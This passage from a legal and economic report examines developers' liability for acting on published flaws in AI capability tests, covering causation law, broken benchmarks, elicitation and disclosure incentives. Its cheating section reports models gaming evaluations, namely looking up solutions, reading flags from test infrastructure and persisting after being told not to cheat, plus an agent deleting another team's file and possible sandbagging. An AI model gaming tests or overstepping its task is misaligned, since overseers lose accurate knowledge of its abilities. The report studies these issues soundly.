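The hospital's claim against A is much easier to prove, at least if A's earlier tests covered the model in question. A might argue that a retest would have changed nothing, since A had already ignored the same result once. But the hospital could then base its claim on the missing safeguards instead of the missing retest, and it would no longer have to guess what a retest would have shown. The hospital could try the same approach against B by arguing that nobody should release a model on a discredited score without extra safeguards. B would answer that it could have met its duty with a retest, and that a score of 14% would have justified the release.

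### Criminals as an intervening cause

B will also argue that the criminals caused the damage. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend in American law is that a third party's misuse breaks the chain of causation only if the defendant couldn't have foreseen it. A company that runs hacking tests to find out whether criminals could misuse its models can't easily claim that such misuse was unforeseeable. Still, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, worries that existing law may let developers escape liability when someone deliberately misuses or alters a model.

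English law looks less favourable to the hospital. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a non-binding statement on how English law applies to harm from AI, which may well influence judges. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), it compares AI developers to knife manufacturers, who know that some people stab others but generally aren't liable when they do. A developer is similarly unlikely to be liable for a criminal's misuse of its system unless the system was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. Liability for a more general-purpose system would require more extreme circumstances.

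The paper would help the hospital with both exceptions. Before day 0, B could say that its model looked harmless on the usual test. Afterwards, it had reason to suspect otherwise and had safeguards available. The hospital still might not persuade a judge that a general-purpose model with a score of 31% was "obviously dangerous".

The taskforce takes nearly the opposite view when an AI system causes harm by acting autonomously. It thinks the developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. So if B's model broke into the hospital while pursuing an innocent task, the hospital would have a much better claim than if a gang had directed the model, even though the same flawed test missed the same ability in both cases.

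Section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* also limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful, as *New Duty and Causation Analysis* (Reynolds and Scales, 2010) explains. Suppose B's model gives a patient dangerous medical advice on day 125. A retest begun on day 120 would have kept the model off the market until day 141, so the patient can argue that B's failure to retest was a but-for cause. But B was careless about the risk of hacking, so the patient would need a different claim.

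Courts may decide how far developers are liable for their users' crimes before they hear any case about a capability test. OpenAI faces 30 new suits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, in addition to the Florida State University suit (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*).

### When courts relax the burden of proof

Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that judges often ease the burden of proving causation when the ordinary rules would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. For example, in cases about missing warnings, some courts presume that the injured person would have heeded a proper one. A court could similarly presume that B would have acted on a bad score. That presumption would cover only what B would have done, so the hospital would still have to prove the rest.

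A broader rule comes from *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court case. According to Quimbee's summary for law students, a naval hospital's prescription told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. She developed a serious lung condition and died during the lawsuit. Judge Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. Skipping a hacking retest is careless because it makes a successful attack more likely, so the hospital would rely on this case against B. B would answer that hospitals suffered break-ins long before capable AI models existed, and that many other models were available.

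California has gone further and shifted the burden of proof. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his five-year-old son had drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, although a statute required one. The state's supreme court held that the motel had to prove that the missing lifeguard was not a cause of the deaths. Nobody had seen the drownings, and a lifeguard could have testified about how they happened.

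A skipped retest also leaves a gap in the evidence, but an expert can often repeat the test, whereas nobody could repeat the afternoon at the pool. Plaintiff Magazine's *My dog ate your evidence* explains that California courts consider which side knows the facts and holds the evidence, and expect the defendant's wrongdoing to have made proof practically impossible. The hospital's argument for shifting the burden of proof would therefore be strongest against a developer that had deleted the model or its logs. If the model still existed and would have scored 14% on a retest, B could meet the burden anyway.

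Clear fault also helps the hospital. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had gone overboard and had not been seen for more than five hours. A rescue might easily have failed, yet the court awarded full damages. The hospital would probably get more leniency of this kind against A, which stayed silent, than against B, which delayed.

English law has a narrower relaxation for cases where several careless parties contribute to one injury and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce sees no reason in principle why it couldn't apply to AI. It might help if a gang used models from A, B and C and could have managed without any one of them, but it wouldn't help the hospital prove that B's retest would have led to different safeguards. In the EU, the new directive's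 presumptions could help an injured patient, though not the hospital.

### Two questions of fact

Much of the disagreement between the five views depends on facts, such as how reliable published findings are and how quickly they change. If B's retest is worth $2.5 million when the paper is right and nothing when it is wrong, B should run it whenever the paper has more than a 16% chance of being right, even though many such papers will be mistaken. But if researchers published a new flaw every month, retesting a single model would take 36 weeks of the year and cost $4.8 million, and some of the corrected tests would be out of date before B had finished. The less reliable and shorter-lived the findings are, the stronger the case for waiting until other developers or a public authority have checked them.

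A legal duty could also affect whether developers look for flaws. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) concludes, much as Ramakrishnan does, that AI developers have too little incentive to look for harmful behaviour. If fear of liability had stopped A from looking, that alone wouldn't have hurt anyone, since A kept the result to itself. The same fear would do harm if it stopped companies that would have fixed their tests or warned their competitors.

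## How reliable published findings are and how quickly developers act on them

Most of the flaws that researchers published in 2025 and 2026 seem to be real. But estimates of their size vary greatly, and OpenAI has already retracted one of the fixes it recommended. The best-documented cases mostly concern programming tests, which anyone can download and check. Few outsiders can inspect the private tests that developers use for dangerous abilities, so the public record may be a poor guide to how sound those tests are.

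### Answer keys and graders

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from open-source software. A model reads a description of each bug and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers had checked 1,699 candidate tasks and thrown out the bad ones. Developers then reported scores on it with most major releases.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. A model could fix the bug and still fail because of faults in the hidden tests. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, these tests required details that the description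 never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.

If those 82 tasks are effectively impossible, a model can't legitimately score much above 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But the auditors looked only at tasks that were hard for o3, so they would have missed most tasks whose tests were too easy to pass.

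Other errors made scores too high. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recite parts of some tasks or their solutions, which means they had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In July 2025, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) had cited research showing that some wrong repairs passed the hidden tests, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. Because the test was too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others, and models had memorised part of it, nobody knows whether the final scores were too high or too low.

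OpenAI told other developers to switch to a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that test later in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the test), while engineers working separately put the number at 249 (34.1%). The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if only 200 tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the test.

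OpenAI retracted its recommendation. A developer that had followed it in February would have switched from a test in which at least 16% of tasks were broken to one in which about 30% were, although models had memorised less of the new test.

Zhu and colleagues looked more widely, at tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions with tools. They wrote a checklist that asks whether a model needs the ability in question to succeed at a task, and whether the grader can recognise success. They applied it to ten popular tests. Seven failed on the first point and seven on the second. The errors ranged from small to absurd:

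- On the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, an agent that did nothing at all scored 38% and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. Some tasks are requests that the agent should refuse, and the grader counted silence as a correct refusal.
- An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, another programming test, without completing any of the work.
- KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated models' ability to write correct code by 31 percentage points.
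- WebArena, a test of browsing, overstated performance by 5.2%.

Experiments confirmed the faults, and other researchers had already reported some of them. Applying the checklist has improved at least one test, the hacking benchmark CVE-Bench, where it reduced the overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points. Cybersecurity experts confirmed that result.

All of these errors make models look more capable than they are, but a physics benchmark initially had the opposite problem. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists and gave them to five AI agents. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong, but when the team went back to the specialists, the specialists' own solutions turned out to contain subtle errors. After these were corrected, Astra was right in all of these cases, and its final score was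 49 out of 50.

Such errors are worrying in tests of dangerous knowledge. Once a model is about as good as the people who wrote the answer key, an answer that differs from the key may well be right, and the errors in the key will understate the ability of the strongest models most. The correction was simple here because the specialists were available and willing to recheck their work.

### Attempts, thinking time and tools

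The running example in earlier sections assumed that a model's score jumps when it gets more attempts. Recent measurements show that the increase ranges from almost nothing to large, depending on the model.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The table shows four of the models at their highest tested settings.

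| Model | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in four | Right four times out of four | Right four times out of four on all four variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Allowing four attempts added 14.9 points to the weakest model's score but only 0.1 points to the score of the strongest model, Astra, partly because Astra had almost no room to improve. Extra attempts could still help a strong model on a harder test, such as a hacking test where models start at 12%. Because the increase varies so much between models, a developer can't simply add the average increase from a published paper to its own model's score.

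Scores also depend on how much computing a model uses to reason before it answers, which developers let users choose. On the strictest measure, shown in the last column, Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% at low effort and 67.6% at its highest setting. GPT-6 Astra lost only 2.5 points at low effort, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, lost between 18 and 20. The effect also varied by type of task. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about what is in a picture.

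Chandra and colleagues compared the same agents with and without web search. Astra solved 49 problems with search and 46 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way, and the open model GLM 5.3 solved fewer with search (21) than without it (26). They ran the full set only once per agent in each condition, so chance could explain all of these differences. The agents could write and run code in both conditions, so the comparison doesn't show how a model would perform with no tools.

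A developer can usually fix weak elicitation by allowing more attempts and choosing the highest setting. This can also be cheap. A full run of the physics problems cost between $36 and $276 for the agents billed by usage. The difficulty is knowing when to stop, because there is always another prompt or tool to try.

#### Consistency

Kelly and colleagues were mainly interested in whether models answered correctly every time on every variant of a question. The five best models they tested got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single attempt but averaged only 85.8% on this stricter measure. Small differences between models also became much larger. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure, though 4.4 points of the larger gap came from refusals to answer harmless questions.

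This probably matters more for tests of safeguards than for tests of dangerous abilities. A criminal who fails three times can still get into a hospital's network on the fourth try, but a developer that uses an AI model to spot and block attacks needs it to work every time. A single-attempt score of 97% would make that model look more dependable than it is.

The finding is too new for anyone to have replicated it in full. Kelly and colleagues have published only about a fifth of the questions, to keep the rest out of training data. They also chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. They discarded 115 of the 251 groups of questions that people could reliably solve, for reasons such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer in the key. Test designers who check less carefully presumably publish many questions with such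 flaws.

### Cheating

The clearest dispute over how often models cheat concerns Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the model has to find a hidden string of text called a flag. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three estimates. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its logs. The Meerkat study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis, who works for the security company Dreadnode, found it in 37.1% of successful runs.

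These figures aren't strictly comparable, because NIST counted all runs and the others counted only successes, but that can't explain most of the hundredfold difference. The models and their internet access may also have differed, and the auditors may have looked harder. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 challenges under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 records. The models looked up published solutions, read flags from the system running the test and searched it for other clues. They passed 41.5% of challenges on average but legitimately solved only 26.1%.

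The lower estimates came with warnings. NIST had used old records collected for other purposes, and although people confirmed each case it reported, it cautioned that its search tool could have missed others. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, likewise treats its figures as lower bounds. A developer that had read only the 0.3% estimate could reasonably have decided that an audit wasn't worth the trouble, but that decision would be harder to justify after reading the 37.1% estimate.

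Telling models not to cheat partly fixes the problem. When Kouremetis forbade cheating and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Reading the records and discounting passes obtained by cheating works better. However, a model that gets the flag by breaking into the test's own infrastructure has still shown that it can break into systems, so a developer that discounts all such passes could underestimate it.

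Some models need this kind of audit far more than others. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company ran 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

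These rates don't measure how far cheating inflates a test score. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was using, which is bad behaviour but not an attempt to appear more capable. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, so outsiders can't repeat the exact test. The rates are still a good reason to read Gemini 3.8 Flash's records before trusting any of its scores.

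Models may also recognise that they are being tested or deliberately do worse than they can, although METR thought it unlikely that GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

### One measured delay

The delay between published criticism and a developer's response is easy to date only for SWE-bench Verified. Zhu and colleagues criticised the benchmark in July 2025, and OpenAI announced on 23 February 2026, 30 to 34 weeks later, that it had stopped reporting the scores.

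This is one flaw at one company, so the delay doesn't show how quickly Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceX respond. Even for OpenAI, the delay is hard to interpret. OpenAI didn't present its decision as a response to Zhu and colleagues. It objected mainly to tests that rejected correct repairs and to memorised answers, whereas they had objected to tests that accepted wrong repairs. OpenAI also said it had already been reporting SWE-Bench Pro scores for some months, so it may have lost confidence in the old test well before the announcement.

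It may also be too optimistic for dangerous abilities. OpenAI sells coding tools, so it had a commercial reason to complain about a test that rejected correct code and made its products look worse than they were. A developer has much less reason to hurry when a hacking test understates its model's ability, because a higher score could mean more safeguards or a later release.

Better evidence of how quickly developers respond to published flaws wouldn't be hard to collect. With most major models, developers publish a system card, which lists the tests they ran. A researcher could take 20 published flaws and use the cards to record when each developer first dropped the flawed test, corrected it or explained why it was keeping it. A judge in an AI case would then know more about realistic response times than the judges in *Baker* knew about those of knitting factories.

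### How much changes in the meantime

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, which estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this "time horizon" doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that are largely about software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

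If that pace continues, these are the consequences of different response periods:

| Time to respond | Doublings | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 90 days | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 32 weeks, about as long as OpenAI took | 2 | 4 times |
| Two years, as in *Baker* | 6.7 | 100 times |

If a developer took two years to fix a published flaw in a hacking test, it would by then be testing models that could handle tasks about a hundred times as long as models could when the flaw was published.

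The estimated doubling time has held up fairly well so far. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the same margin applies to the 3.6 months, two years would contain between 6 and 7.4 doublings. The time horizons were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could more than double or halve them. ErnestScribbler also couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

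In 2025, METR first estimated that time horizons were doubling about every seven months, or fewer than four times in two years. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* calculated that they were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

A horizon a hundred times longer doesn't make a model a hundred times as dangerous. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but those measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can train models more easily because a computer can check the answers. Progress may be slower in other fields. Success at hacking is also easy to check, but results in much of biology are not, so a court might reasonably allow developers longer to fix a biology test than a hacking test.

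Fixes also go out of date sooner when models improve quickly. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less. Many of those tasks have since become too easy for newer models. METR added longer tasks early in 2026 and removed some flawed ones, but it needed harder tasks again by November.

Replacing a test gets more expensive as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and probably cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. A developer could spend that money on a test that is useful for less than a year.

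### False alarms and waiting

For developer B in the previous section, a retest cost $0.4 million and was worth $2.5 million if the paper was right, so it made sense if the chance of that was above 16%. This threshold rises and falls in proportion to the cost of the retest.

The most expensive agent run of the physics problems cost $276. If a retest costs that much, B should do it even if it thinks the paper has only a 1 in 9,000 chance of being right. If the retest needs a million dollars' worth of new human comparisons, B should do it only if it thinks that chance is at least 40%. Much of the argument about false alarms is therefore about the price of retesting. Acting on a wrong paper is a trivial mistake if B only has to rerun an existing test with more attempts, but a serious one if B has to build a new test.

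B could also wait for somebody to replicate the finding. Suppose that takes six weeks and B releases a model every 17 weeks. There is about a 35% chance that a release falls within those six weeks. If B thinks the paper is as likely to be right as wrong, the expected cost of waiting is

0.5 × 0.35 × $2.5 million = about $0.44 million.

The expected cost of acting on a false alarm, with a retest at $0.4 million, is

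0.5 × $0.4 million = $0.2 million.

So a developer that had to choose one policy in advance should retest immediately. But B knows its own release schedule. If no release is due for two months, it loses little by waiting for the replication, and if one is due next week, it should retest or add safeguards before releasing. Models already in use need separate treatment because people can misuse them every day. If the $2.5 million is spread evenly over a year of use, waiting six weeks gives up about $0.3 million of it when the paper is right. That is less than the retest costs, but criminals could misuse the model during those six weeks, and for a model that could do much greater damage, the loss from waiting would exceed the cost of the retest.

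A developer that acts too readily, changing its test after every paper, can also no longer compare this year's model with last year's. Developers that moved from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro could not compare their new scores with their old ones, and within months they had reason to distrust SWE-Bench Pro as well. Running the old and new tests side by side for a while would avoid some of this problem, but developers would have to pay to run both.

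A developer that waits for consensus on the size of a flaw could wait a long time and underestimate the flaw in the meantime. If Kouremetis is right, the early estimates of cheating on Cybench were far too low. The direction of the error also matters. Most of the flaws that Zhu and colleagues found made models look more capable than they were, and a developer can usually tolerate such an error for a few months. A flaw that hides a dangerous ability deserves a quicker response, even on weaker evidence.

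### When a finding should bind

Before a finding obliges developers to do more than make cheap checks, independent replication, a known effect on a safety decision and an available fix would be sensible conditions. Here is how the main flaws measure up:

| Flaw | Independently confirmed? | Known effect on a safety decision? | Available fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified rejects correct repairs, and models have memorised answers | Partly; others found different faults in the same test | None known | A replacement that has its own faults |
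| Agent tests reward failure or inaction | For some tests | None known | Yes, at least for CVE-Bench |
| Wrong answers in the physics key | Yes, by the specialists who supplied them | None known | Yes |
| Cheating on Cybench | Yes, but not its frequency | None known | Partial |
| Single attempts hide inconsistency | Not yet | None known | Yes, by reporting repeated runs |

None of them meets all three conditions. They all fail the second, mostly because outsiders can't see the decisions. OpenAI comes closest to admitting an effect. It says that test results inform its decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, and that flawed tests can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. But it doesn't name a release that would have gone differently.

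It would be fairer for the duty to begin when a developer relies on the flawed test, or on one built the same way, and correcting the error could move a model across the developer's own threshold. If researchers had to prove that the flaw affected a particular release, the duty would almost never begin, because the developer holds the evidence and has every reason to keep it private. Developers would have to publish a list of the tests that their release decisions depend on, which would take very little effort and show researchers which tests are worth checking.

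This version also accounts for the size of the error. A 33-point error could put almost any model on the wrong side of the line, while a 5-point error could do so only for a model within 5 points of it. If a company's line is at 50, a 33-point error could change the result for a model scoring 38, but a 5-point error could not.

Replication should mean that a different team has tested different models and found an error in the same direction. The teams needn't agree on the size of the error, as long as the lowest credible estimate could still change the decision. This standard works only if courts don't treat an admitted lower bound, like NIST's 0.3%, as a competing estimate. Two groups at one company reviewing the same list of suspect tasks, as in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, are better than one group but aren't independent. When a full run costs a few hundred dollars, a second team with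 access to the models can repeat it within days. Developers could speed up replication by giving outside researchers that access.

The condition about fixes needs the most care, given what happened to SWE-Bench Pro. An alternative test should count as available only after someone has audited it, even if a respected company recommends it. OpenAI's second audit suggests that AI agents now make such audits much cheaper. Where no sound test exists, developers would have to add safeguards instead.

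Once a finding meets these conditions, the case for a long response period is weak. A developer could have 90 days to respond, or until its next release if that comes sooner. If METR's trend continues, even in 90 days models will become able to handle tasks almost twice as long.

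## Whether a duty makes developers stop looking

A duty to act on published flaws is useful only if people keep finding and publishing them. Wagner and Ramakrishnan both warned that liability can discourage companies from looking for flaws. A small model with invented numbers shows when that would happen, and the records of older reporting programmes give some idea of how often it does.

### When ignorance is cheaper

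Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer's hacking test has a serious flaw. Looking for the flaw costs $200,000, and a proper search will find it if it exists. Fixing it costs $1 million. If nobody fixes it, it causes $5 million of expected harm, all of it to people other than the developer.

A developer that looks pays, on average,

0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = $0.5 million.

If the developer doesn't look, other people lose 0.3 × $5 million = $1.5 million on average. Society is therefore $1 million better off when the developer looks.

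If courts hold developers liable only for flaws they actually knew about, looking still costs $0.5 million and ignorance costs nothing. A developer that cares only about money won't look. (One that does find a flaw will fix it as long as it has more than a 20% chance of having to pay for the harm, because 20% of $5 million is the price of the fix.)

Courts can change this by also making developers pay for failing to look, much as *Borel* expected manufacturers to test their own products. Let p be the chance that such a claim succeeds. Ignorance now costs $1.5 million × p, so looking pays when

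1.5p > 0.5,

or when p is above one third.

That may be hard to reach. The hospital in the earlier example had to prove four things about causation, and with an 80% chance of proving each, it had a 41% chance of proving all four. If there is also an 80% chance that a victim works out which model the criminals used and sues, p is just under 33%. The victim would still have to persuade the court that failing to look was careless.

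A developer might also search poorly on purpose. Suppose a half-hearted search costs the same $0.2 million but finds only half of the flaws, and courts excuse anyone who searched. The developer then pays $0.35 million on average, less than for a thorough search, because it has fewer flaws to fix. But the flaws it misses cause another $0.75 million of expected harm. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of tort law, explains that negligence handles this poorly because a court can include in the standard of care only what it can observe. It can see that a developer ran a search, but it can't easily see how hard the engineers tried. Under strict liability, the developer has a reason to try hard because it pays for the harm caused by any flaws it misses.

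### Which rules reward looking

The basic theory comes from Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. He considered a company that doesn't know whether its activity is dangerous but can pay to find out. Goeschl and Pfrommer (2015), in *Learning by Negligence*, summarise his results for five rules:

- Strict liability gives the company the right incentive to look and to take care.
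- So does negligence, if a company is at fault whenever it either takes too little care or learns too little.
- Negligence also works if courts ask what care would have been reasonable with the knowledge that the company should have acquired.
- It doesn't work if they ask only what care was reasonable given what the company actually knew.
- Nor does it work if they judge the company by the true facts, whether or not it was worth finding them out.

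The common fear that liability will make developers stop looking is therefore about duties based on actual knowledge. A duty based on what developers should have known doesn't reward ignorance if courts apply it reliably. Courts can do that fairly easily when a well-known paper describes the flaw, but it is much harder when the flaw is unpublished, because the judge has to decide how much searching was reasonable.

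Developers can also spend too much on looking for flaws. In *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) describe an argument by Kaplow and Shavell that negligence law can give companies too much incentive to obtain information, because a company that meets the standard of care escapes liability for the harm that remains. Suppose looking costs $0.9 million, and the fix costs $1 million but only cuts the harm from $5 million to $2 million. Finding a flaw then saves society $2 million. With a 30% chance of finding one, the search is worth $0.6 million to society, which is less than it costs. But if courts would otherwise certainly make the developer pay the full $5 million, finding and fixing the flaw saves the developer $4 million. The search is then worth $1.2 million to the developer, so it searches. This is probably the smaller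 problem in AI, because causation is so difficult to prove.

Insurance can make ignorance attractive again, even under strict liability. If a company investigates and learns that it is a bad risk, its insurer will charge it more, whereas a company that stays ignorant pays a premium based on the average risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious company may prefer the certain premium even if the information is free. They acknowledge that insurers can raise premiums after a bad year, which weakens the effect. The effect is more likely to matter for the six-person company that adapts a model for hospitals than for a frontier developer, which can absorb much larger losses.

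Goeschl and Pfrommer add a case in which strict liability does worse than negligence. If people can learn how risky a technology is only by using it, strict liability may keep everyone from using it, so nobody learns the risk. A well-designed negligence rule lets the users who benefit most go first. Some evaluation flaws come to light only after release, but that is a poor argument for releasing a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because the harm could far outweigh the value of what was learned.

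### Good news and bad news

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows why a law requiring developers to disclose whatever they find could backfire. In the paper's model, companies can pay to learn how dangerous their products are, and customers buy less of a product they think is dangerous.

Suppose a developer would gain $0.6 million in profit from good news about its test and lose $1 million from bad news. Looking still costs $0.2 million. If disclosure is voluntary, the developer can announce good news and keep quiet about bad news, so the expected gain from looking is 0.7 × 0.6 = $0.42 million, which is more than the cost. If it must disclose both, the expected gain falls to 0.42 − 0.3 × 1 = $0.12 million, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't look.

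Companies can stay silent because customers can't tell a company that found something bad from one that never looked, so they are somewhat suspicious of both. Polinsky and Shavell therefore conclude that either rule can be better. Mandatory disclosure gives customers a larger share of what companies know, but it also leads companies to find out less. Polinsky and Shavell reach the same conclusion under negligence, because companies in their model take the required care and so never have to pay damages.

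The case for voluntary disclosure looks weaker in AI. Its main advantage is that companies find and announce more good news, which helps customers choose. The hospital in the running example isn't a customer, and it needs somebody to act on the bad news. Polinsky and Shavell also assumed that each company makes a different product, to keep one company's disclosure from affecting the others. When companies share a hacking test, the effect on other companies is most of the reason to want disclosure.

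They argue that if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, it should also make them disclose the results. A duty to disclose discourages investigation only because companies can choose not to look.

### Telling past victims whom to sue

A developer that admits a flaw may also invite claims about models it has already released. *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) studies this problem for recalls. When Bayer withdrew its cholesterol drug Baycol in 2001, nobody had sued over it, although the label already warned of the risk. Within a year, Bayer faced close to 15,000 lawsuits.

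In Ben-Shahar's model, a manufacturer learns after launch that its product may be harmful. These are the main quantities:

- V is the value of future sales.
- q is the probability that the product is harmful.
- H is the harm among future users if it is.
- π is the share of that harm that the product really causes, since some users would have become ill anyway.
- α is past sales divided by future sales.

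Withdrawing the product is worthwhile for society when V < πqH. Without a recall, only users whom the product really injured can win their claims. After a recall, Ben-Shahar assumes, every past user who has suffered the harm sues and wins. The manufacturer therefore withdraws the product only when

V < qH[π(1 + α) − α].

Suppose qH is $10 million and π is 0.8. A recall benefits society if future sales are worth less than $8 million. If past sales equal future sales, the manufacturer recalls the product only if future sales are worth less than $6 million. If past sales are three times as large, that threshold falls to $2 million. The manufacturer becomes more reluctant to recall the product the longer it has been on the market. It also spends too little on research, because it expects not to act on some of the results. The New Jersey court in *Beshada* hoped that more liability would encourage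 safety research, but Ben-Shahar argues that it can discourage it.

His assumption that every past user wins after a recall is extreme, and a milder one would shrink the effect. Unlike Bayer, a developer can also retest its model and add safeguards without announcing anything, so fear of claims over past harm shouldn't do much to prevent these fixes. That fear is much more likely to stop the developer from telling anyone else. If a developer announces that its hacking test was misleading for the past year, every hospital attacked that year has a reason to ask which model the criminals used.

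Ben-Shahar's remedy is to reduce the liability of manufacturers that recall a product, or increase it for those that don't. He admits that the ideal adjustment depends on π, which courts usually can't observe in a single case.

### When a developer would publish

A duty that binds every developer changes the incentive to publish a flaw, because publication then imposes costs on competitors. Suppose five developers use the same flawed test, and one has already found and fixed the flaw. If it publishes, the other four must each spend $1 million to comply. If the publisher gains 10% of what its rivals spend, perhaps because their releases are late, it gains $0.4 million by publishing.

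The developer has to weigh that gain against the risk from its older models. If publishing adds a 2% chance of a $10 million judgment, the expected cost is $0.2 million, and the developer publishes. At 5%, the expected cost is $0.5 million, and it keeps quiet. Without a duty, rivals could ignore the paper, and the developer would gain nothing from their expenses. So a general duty can encourage a company that has already fixed its own tests to publish.

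Unfortunately, this incentive also encourages the publisher to announce a flaw without sharing the fix. If the publisher includes a corrected test that cuts each rival's cost to $0.2 million, its own gain falls to $0.08 million.

If none of the five has fixed the flaw, a company that publishes must spend $1 million on its own test to gain $0.4 million, so all five are better off saying nothing. Companies have made similar agreements before. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. That case concerned better technology, not hidden test results, but it shows that companies may prefer a low common standard and that rewarding the first company to speak can break such an agreement.

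Outside researchers have no past releases to defend and no model to fix. They may even lead developers to look less. If outsiders were certain to find the flaw before it did any harm, a developer that waited would pay only for the fix, which averages $0.3 million, instead of $0.5 million. Looking less would be harmless as long as outsiders did find the flaw in time.

The table shows which effect is likely to be strongest.

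| Situation | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The test is private, and only known flaws create liability | The developer doesn't look |
| The test is private, and courts often punish failure to look | The developer looks, fixes the flaw and says nothing |
| Several developers share the test, and one has already fixed it | It publishes if the harm to its rivals benefits it more than old claims would cost |
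| Several developers share the test, and none has fixed it | They keep quiet |
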